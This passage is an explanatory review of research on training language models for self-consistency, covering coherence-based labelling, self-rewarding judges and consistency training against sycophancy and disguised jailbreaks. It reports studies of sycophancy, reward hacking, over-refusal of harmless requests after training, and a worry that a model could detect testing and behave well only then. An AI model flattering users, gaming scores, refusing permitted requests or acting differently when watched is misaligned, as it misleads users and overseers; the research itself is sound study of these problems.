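Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to any label that fits the other two. The mutual predictability of each labelling is then 3 × ln 0.9, or about −0.32. Neither labelling breaks a rule, so ICM gives them the same score. A probe that was fully confident in either labelling would also have a CCS loss of zero on B and C.

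Adding logical rules does not necessarily help. Burns and colleagues suggested using conjunctions to tell which of a probe's two groups of answers is the true one. A is true and C is false, so "A and C" is false. Reversing every label would make "A and C" true and A false, which breaks the rule for "and". But a person who believed that the second stop was somewhere else would call A false, C true and "A and C" false, without contradiction. Conjunctions can therefore rule out a complete reversal of the labels, but not a coherent set of false beliefs.

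Choosing between the two labellings requires information from outside the three claims. One trusted label would be enough here, because subtracting 15 from 60 confirms A, and the rules then determine B and C. That label and the rules would not settle claims about a different problem, so each group of claims with no logical connection to the others needs its own trusted label or some other link to them.

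ICM gets its extra information from the pretrained model. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. The model assigns a probability to one answer, then to the next given the first, and so on. Suppose it considers A true with probability 0.7, and again gives 0.9 to each later label that fits the earlier ones. The two labellings then have probabilities of

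$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.567 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.243$$

The true labelling is now more coherent. But if the model tends to overlook the second stop and gives A a probability of 0.2, the true labelling scores 0.162 and the false one 0.648, making the false labelling more coherent. The logical links are the same in both cases, so the model's initial belief about A determines the outcome.

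A more probable set of answers also takes fewer bits to describe, about 0.8 for the true labelling in the first case and 2.0 for the false one. Qiu and colleagues use this to relate coherence to the older statistical idea of preferring simple explanations when data are scarce. They prove that, among methods that penalize long descriptions, the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring length with a model that closely matches the process that produces the correct answers. They conclude that the supervision in methods such as ICM is already present in the pretrained model. Their theorem assumes that some correct labels are available, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that it extends to training without any labels.

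Trusted labels on easy questions might provide the missing information for harder ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple comparisons of which number is larger, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, while no method without labels exceeded 0.75 when at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe. With the 8B model, the probe reached only 0.67. Combining easy labels with the CCS loss helped only sometimes.

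Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to three sets of moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, partly because competing moral frameworks and widespread biases make trusted labels harder to construct for moral questions. But two people with different moral views can each be perfectly coherent, so coherence cannot determine which view a model should follow.

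### Reward models trained on their own consistency

Reward models face a similar problem because there is often no single correct judgement of which reply is better. In self-rewarding training, a language model writes several replies, rates them itself and is trained to prefer the ones it rated highest. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) noticed that such a model's preference between two replies to the same prompt can be measured in two ways. The first is to prompt the model to compare them. The second uses the model's probabilities, because training on preferences makes a preferred reply more probable than it was in a reference model. The preferred reply is then the one whose probability has grown by the larger factor. In Mistral-7B, the two measures disagreed on 48 to 52 percent of reply pairs, about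 the rate expected by chance.

Zhou and colleagues' method, SCIR, adds a loss that pulls each judge towards the other whenever the other is confident, and trains the model to reply using only pairs where the judges agree. Agreement between the judges rose over three rounds. On RewardBench, a set of reply pairs with known preferences, the judges were more accurate where they agreed than either was alone. For the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B, accuracy on the agreed pairs rose from round to round with SCIR and fell with ordinary self-rewarding. The comparison is not exact, because the judges agreed on different pairs under each method.

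The replies also improved. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate rose from 10.8 to 24.9 percent. With ordinary self-rewarding, it ended at 10.7 percent. In the last round, the win rate rose by 6.4 points with the consistency loss and by 4.2 without it, so the loss accounts for about a third of that round's gain. Scores for general knowledge and maths hardly changed.

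*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) trains a judge that writes a critique of two replies and then picks one. The judge evaluates each pair eight times. As in majority-vote training, the label comes from the judge's own verdicts, but ConsistRM adds the average of the current verdicts to the average of the labels from earlier rounds and uses whichever reply the sum favours. For example, if five of the eight verdicts favour reply A, the current average is 0.25 towards A. If three of four earlier labels favoured B, the past average is 0.5 towards B, so B becomes the label. Verdicts that match the label receive a reward of 1, and the others receive −1. Matching verdicts also receive a small bonus if their critiques resemble the other critiques.

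Average accuracy over five benchmarks, in percent, was:

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote (TTRL) | Human labels | ConsistRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 73.5 |

Without the earlier labels, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.4, slightly below the untrained model. These labels probably help in the same way as the slowly changing teacher in Co-rewarding, by keeping a new habit from immediately determining its own label.

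ConsistRM used human labels to choose its training data. Liang and colleagues removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. The model was more likely to get the remaining pairs wrong, so this filtering may have made the task harder, but it can't be done without human labels.

Accuracy and consistency both improved, but in different proportions for the two models. On a benchmark of people's choices between chatbot replies, ConsistRM raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63.8 to 67.7 percent, while training on human labels raised it to 65.4. For Qwen3-4B, most of ConsistRM's lead over human labels came from JudgeBench, which counts a verdict only if it is right whichever reply comes first. On RewardBench, with each pair shown in a single order, Qwen3-4B scored 80.3 percent after ConsistRM and 80.0 after training on human labels. When it had to be right in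 both orders, the scores were 74.2 and 71.4, so ConsistRM's advantage on this benchmark was almost entirely in consistency.

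## Training a model to ignore irrelevant changes in the prompt

The methods so far reward agreement to try to make answers more accurate, but sometimes stability is itself part of the aim. Suppose a model answers 25 to the problem about Henry's ride, then switches to 40 when the user adds "I think the answer is 40", even though the added sentence gives no reason to change the answer. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. Training a model to answer as it would have without the hint targets sycophancy directly and needs no answer key.

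### Copying the reply to the clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a simple way to do this, called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT):

1. Give the model a question without a hint (the clean prompt) and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a hint in favour of a randomly chosen answer option.
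3. Train the model to produce the recorded reply when it sees the hinted prompt.

If $y$ is the recorded reply and $x_{\text{hint}}$ the hinted prompt, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{hint}}, y_{<t})$$

The target comes from the model's state before training, so it does not shift as a majority answer can. The loss moves the hinted reply towards the clean one, and never the reverse. The researchers decided which of the two prompts to trust, which gives the training information that a majority vote lacks.

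Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs and 10,000 ordinary instructions. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a hint favoured it. On new sets of questions, training reduced this difference from 23 to 3 percentage points. It fell only to 16 points in a control model trained on its own replies to clean prompts.

The training also reduced the average effect of eight other kinds of bias from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model abandoned a correct answer 17 percent of the time instead of 50. But it still changed its answer 49 percent of the time when two options swapped places, down from 51. Its answers to ten paraphrases of the same question varied as much as the control's, and slightly more than before training. The model had learned to discount several kinds of misleading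 text, but it had not become stable in general.

Chua and colleagues cared about hints mainly because models rarely mention them. In one example, GPT-3.5 reasoned that an oil spill reduces the nutrients available to plants, but after a hint it argued that a spill increases them. Someone who read only the second reply would not know that the hint had produced it. Chua and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it lets people predict how the model will behave on other prompts, and conclude that "consistency, not correctness, is ultimately the key requirement for faithfulness".

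### Matching outputs or activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that acts inside the network. Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the activations that pass from layer to layer while the model reads each prompt. If $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta_0$ are the original parameters and $\theta$ the ones in training, the loss is

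$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,l}\; \big\| h_{t,l}(x_{\text{hint}};\theta) - h_{t,l}(x_{\text{clean}};\theta_0) \big\|^2$$

The average covers only the matching tokens at the end of the two prompts, because training on every position made the model unstable. ACT never uses a reply, so its target is the original model's internal state just before it starts to answer.

An experiment without training suggested that this could work. Irpan and colleagues copied activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B as it read a hinted prompt. The model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without the copying.

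They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the latter's reasoning mode turned off. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Avoids wrong hint: untrained | BCT | ACT | MMLU accuracy: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
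| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

The Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points with little change in general knowledge. Gemini had less room to improve, and ACT barely changed it. The source of the replies also mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on replies from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU fell to 66.4 percent and it followed wrong hints more often.

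The same methods can make a model more resistant to harmful requests. A model may refuse a harmful request stated plainly but comply when it is disguised. The plain request serves as the clean prompt, and the refusal is the target. Irpan and colleagues used only requests that the model refused in plain form and answered in disguise. On one test set, disguised requests succeeded against Gemini 67.8 percent of the time before training, 52.2 percent after ACT and 2.9 percent after BCT.

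BCT also made Gemini more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. On one set of 105 such requests, the share it answered fell from 98.1 percent to 73.1 percent after BCT and to 95.2 percent after ACT. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce this effect, but they did not test this.

### Practising on hinted prompts

BCT trains on replies to clean prompts, so the model never learns from what it would itself write after a hint. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model reply to the hinted prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model sees the clean prompt and scores each token of that reply. Training reduces the average of

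$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{hint}}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{frozen}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, y_{<t})$$

so tokens that the frozen copy finds unlikely become less probable.

Across three models, the new method cut the rate of giving the suggested wrong answer from 15.4 to 8.1 percent, while BCT cut it to 11.2 percent. The new method also did less damage to other abilities. In the sycophancy experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three general benchmarks after BCT, but stayed within about 7 points of its original scores with the new method. Han and colleagues also trained an attacker against each protected model. The new method blocked about 99 percent of the attacker's disguised requests. They report conflicting figures for BCT, 87 percent in the summary and about 95 percent in the results.

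In another experiment, instead of removing a hint from the frozen copy's prompt, Han and colleagues added a safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes for children under two. The model in training had to give similar advice without seeing the fact. So the target can come from whichever prompt people expect to produce the better reply. The researchers note that the method weakens if no available prompt makes the frozen copy behave well.

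### The case for consistency as a general objective

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should optimize language models for self-consistency in general. They use the term more broadly than researchers who study voting over a model's answers, to cover any required relation between a model's replies to related prompts. Ordinary training scores each reply separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when replies are compared. In their example, a model gives two replies that might each pass on their own. It tells a user who thinks the flavouring MSG is safe that it is totally safe, and it advises a user who thinks MSG is harmful against eating too much.

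Their framework needs a relation $R$ between prompts and a relation $S$ that the replies should then satisfy:

$$\phi = \mathbf{1}[R \rightarrow S] - 1$$

The score is −1 if $R$ holds and $S$ fails, and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, $R$ means that two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different preferences, and $S$ means that the replies agree. Other choices of $R$ and $S$ cover sensitivity to paraphrase, unequal treatment of users from different backgrounds, and contradictions between statements. The framework also extends to whether a model's stated reasoning or confidence matches what it does. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that checking confidence against accuracy still requires an outside source of truth.

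They suggest adding $\phi$ to an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}$, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

One objection is that this only shifts the difficulty to specifying the relations. Pres and colleagues respond that judging whether two replies are consistent is usually easier than writing the right reply. That seems true when different users ask the same question, but deciding which differences between prompts should matter can be as hard as the original problem.

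They also accept that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming uselessly cautious, which is why they want $\mathcal{L}$ in the objective. They consider it an open empirical question whether consistency training makes models too rigid for tasks that depend on context. One objection is that, historically, general architectures trained on large amounts of data have often overtaken hand-built structure. They answer that their constraints apply to behaviour and do not restrict the architecture.

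In an appendix to the March 2026 version, Pres and colleagues discuss two safety concerns. If people judge consistency by reading a model's explanations, training may reward explanations that merely sound plausible. Strong pressure for consistency might also lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when people are testing it and behave well only then. They reply that a model that accurately describes its own behaviour should be easier to oversee, and might report an intention to deceive. This reply depends on the descriptions being accurate, and they concede that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee honesty.

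### When the clean reply is wrong

A more serious objection is that consistency training trains a model to copy its clean reply whether or not that reply is right. If a model wrongly answers 40 to Henry's problem without a hint, BCT trains it to answer 40 even when the user suggests 25, which makes the error harder to correct. In the framework of Pres and colleagues, a model that answers 40 to both prompts gets the top score for consistency, so only the other part of the objective could correct it.

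In practice, BCT often teaches a model to reject correct hints. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,213 multiple-choice questions with hints. The hint was correct on 239 of them. Gemma's answer without the hint was wrong on 144 of those, and Llama's was wrong on 114, so BCT trained the models to keep their wrong answers on these questions.

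Copying can also spread bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. They made some models sycophantic using examples in which a user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. These models also confirmed wrong answers. ACT then increased sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average. BCT increased it by 10.0 points, but this could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs.

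The same two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score a task, by 55.2 and 48.5 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already uniform and weakens behaviour that varies. Their sycophantic models praised and agreed in much the same way each time, while reward hacking took many forms.

They attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used normal models, which usually behaved well on clean prompts, whereas the deliberately sycophantic models often misbehaved on them too. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In their printed example, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so it contains no opinion to agree with.

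Pres and colleagues cite this result as a warning and advise training on other objectives at the same time. That would help if those objectives included trusted answers, but someone who had only the model's own replies would still be training it to repeat its mistakes.

### Consistency as a goal and as an indicator

The objection matters less if the aim is to stop hints from swaying a model, because comparing its answers with and without hints measures this directly. A model that answers 40 both times should pass, since the hint did not influence it. If the aim is a correct answer, the comparison is only an indicator, and here it is misleading because 40 is wrong. Even a model that ignored hints perfectly would only be as accurate on hinted prompts as it is on clean ones.

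Pres and colleagues similarly distinguish consistency as an end in itself from consistency as a way to improve other abilities. Majority-vote rewards for maths belong to the second kind, since nobody wants a model to repeat an answer for its own sake.

Even when consistency is the goal, it has to be measured carefully. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that how often answers change depends on both how far a claim moves the model and how confident the model was in its original answer. Suppose a claim lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2, and there is one wrong alternative. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.60 drops to 0.17 and switches, while a model that started at 0.95 drops to 0.72 and keeps its answer. Sharpening could therefore make a model look less sycophantic even if claims shifted its log-odds just as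 much.

### A prompt change that carries evidence

The distinction is harder to apply when the added text gives a reason. If a user writes "Remember that he stopped again 15 miles before the end", a model that had answered 40 should change its answer. The relation $R$ does not hold, because the two prompts differ in something relevant. Someone has to judge a change to be irrelevant before consistency becomes a goal, and that judgement cannot come from the model's agreement with itself. For instance, a patient's age should affect advice about a dose of medicine but not the answer to a question about history.

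A bare opinion can be evidence too. In the earlier example, a model gives the wrong answer 40 a probability of 0.40, the right answer 25 a probability of 0.35, and another wrong answer 0.25. Assume that these probabilities are well calibrated, and that the user suggests 25. If such users are right 80 percent of the time and otherwise pick either wrong answer equally often, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(25 \mid \text{hint}) = \frac{0.35 \times 0.8}{0.35 \times 0.8 + 0.40 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.1} \approx 0.81$$

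The model should switch to 25. If users only guess among the three answers, the probability stays at 0.35 and the model should ignore their guesses. Chua and colleagues chose their hints at random, so ignoring them was right in training, but it may be wrong with users who know the subject.

Most tests would not reveal this drawback, because they use only hints that point to wrong answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates regressive sycophancy, where pushback turns a right answer into a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, where it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Reducing regressive sycophancy is a clear improvement, but reducing progressive sycophancy can keep a model from correcting its mistakes.

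Gupta and colleagues measured both effects for four methods, including BCT and ACT. They took questions the models got wrong without a hint and added a hint suggesting either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. Training greatly reduced both rates, by nearly the same amount. The hint came before the question in training, and the methods were usually much less effective when it came after the answer options instead. When the hint was at the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the effect of wrong hints.

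Their test was demanding. A bare hint looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and the models had to answer with a single letter, so a model that did not know the answer had little basis for telling good hints from bad. Hints that include a reason would be a fairer test of whether consistency training makes models ignore evidence. Chua and colleagues tried arguments only for wrong answers, and training reduced the effect of those arguments slightly, from 67 to 59 points. They also found that training lowered accuracy from 52.4 to 45.0 percent on tasks where the instructions require the model to repeat a user's mistake.

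Gupta and colleagues also tried to make BCT selective by using the answer key to correct or remove wrong targets. This mostly weakened the training, and correct hints still lost about as much influence as wrong ones. They point to a more promising approach by Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning with hints that were correct half the time. The reward was for the right answer, whether or not the hint was correct. Those models still did well when the hint was correct, but the reward required an answer key.
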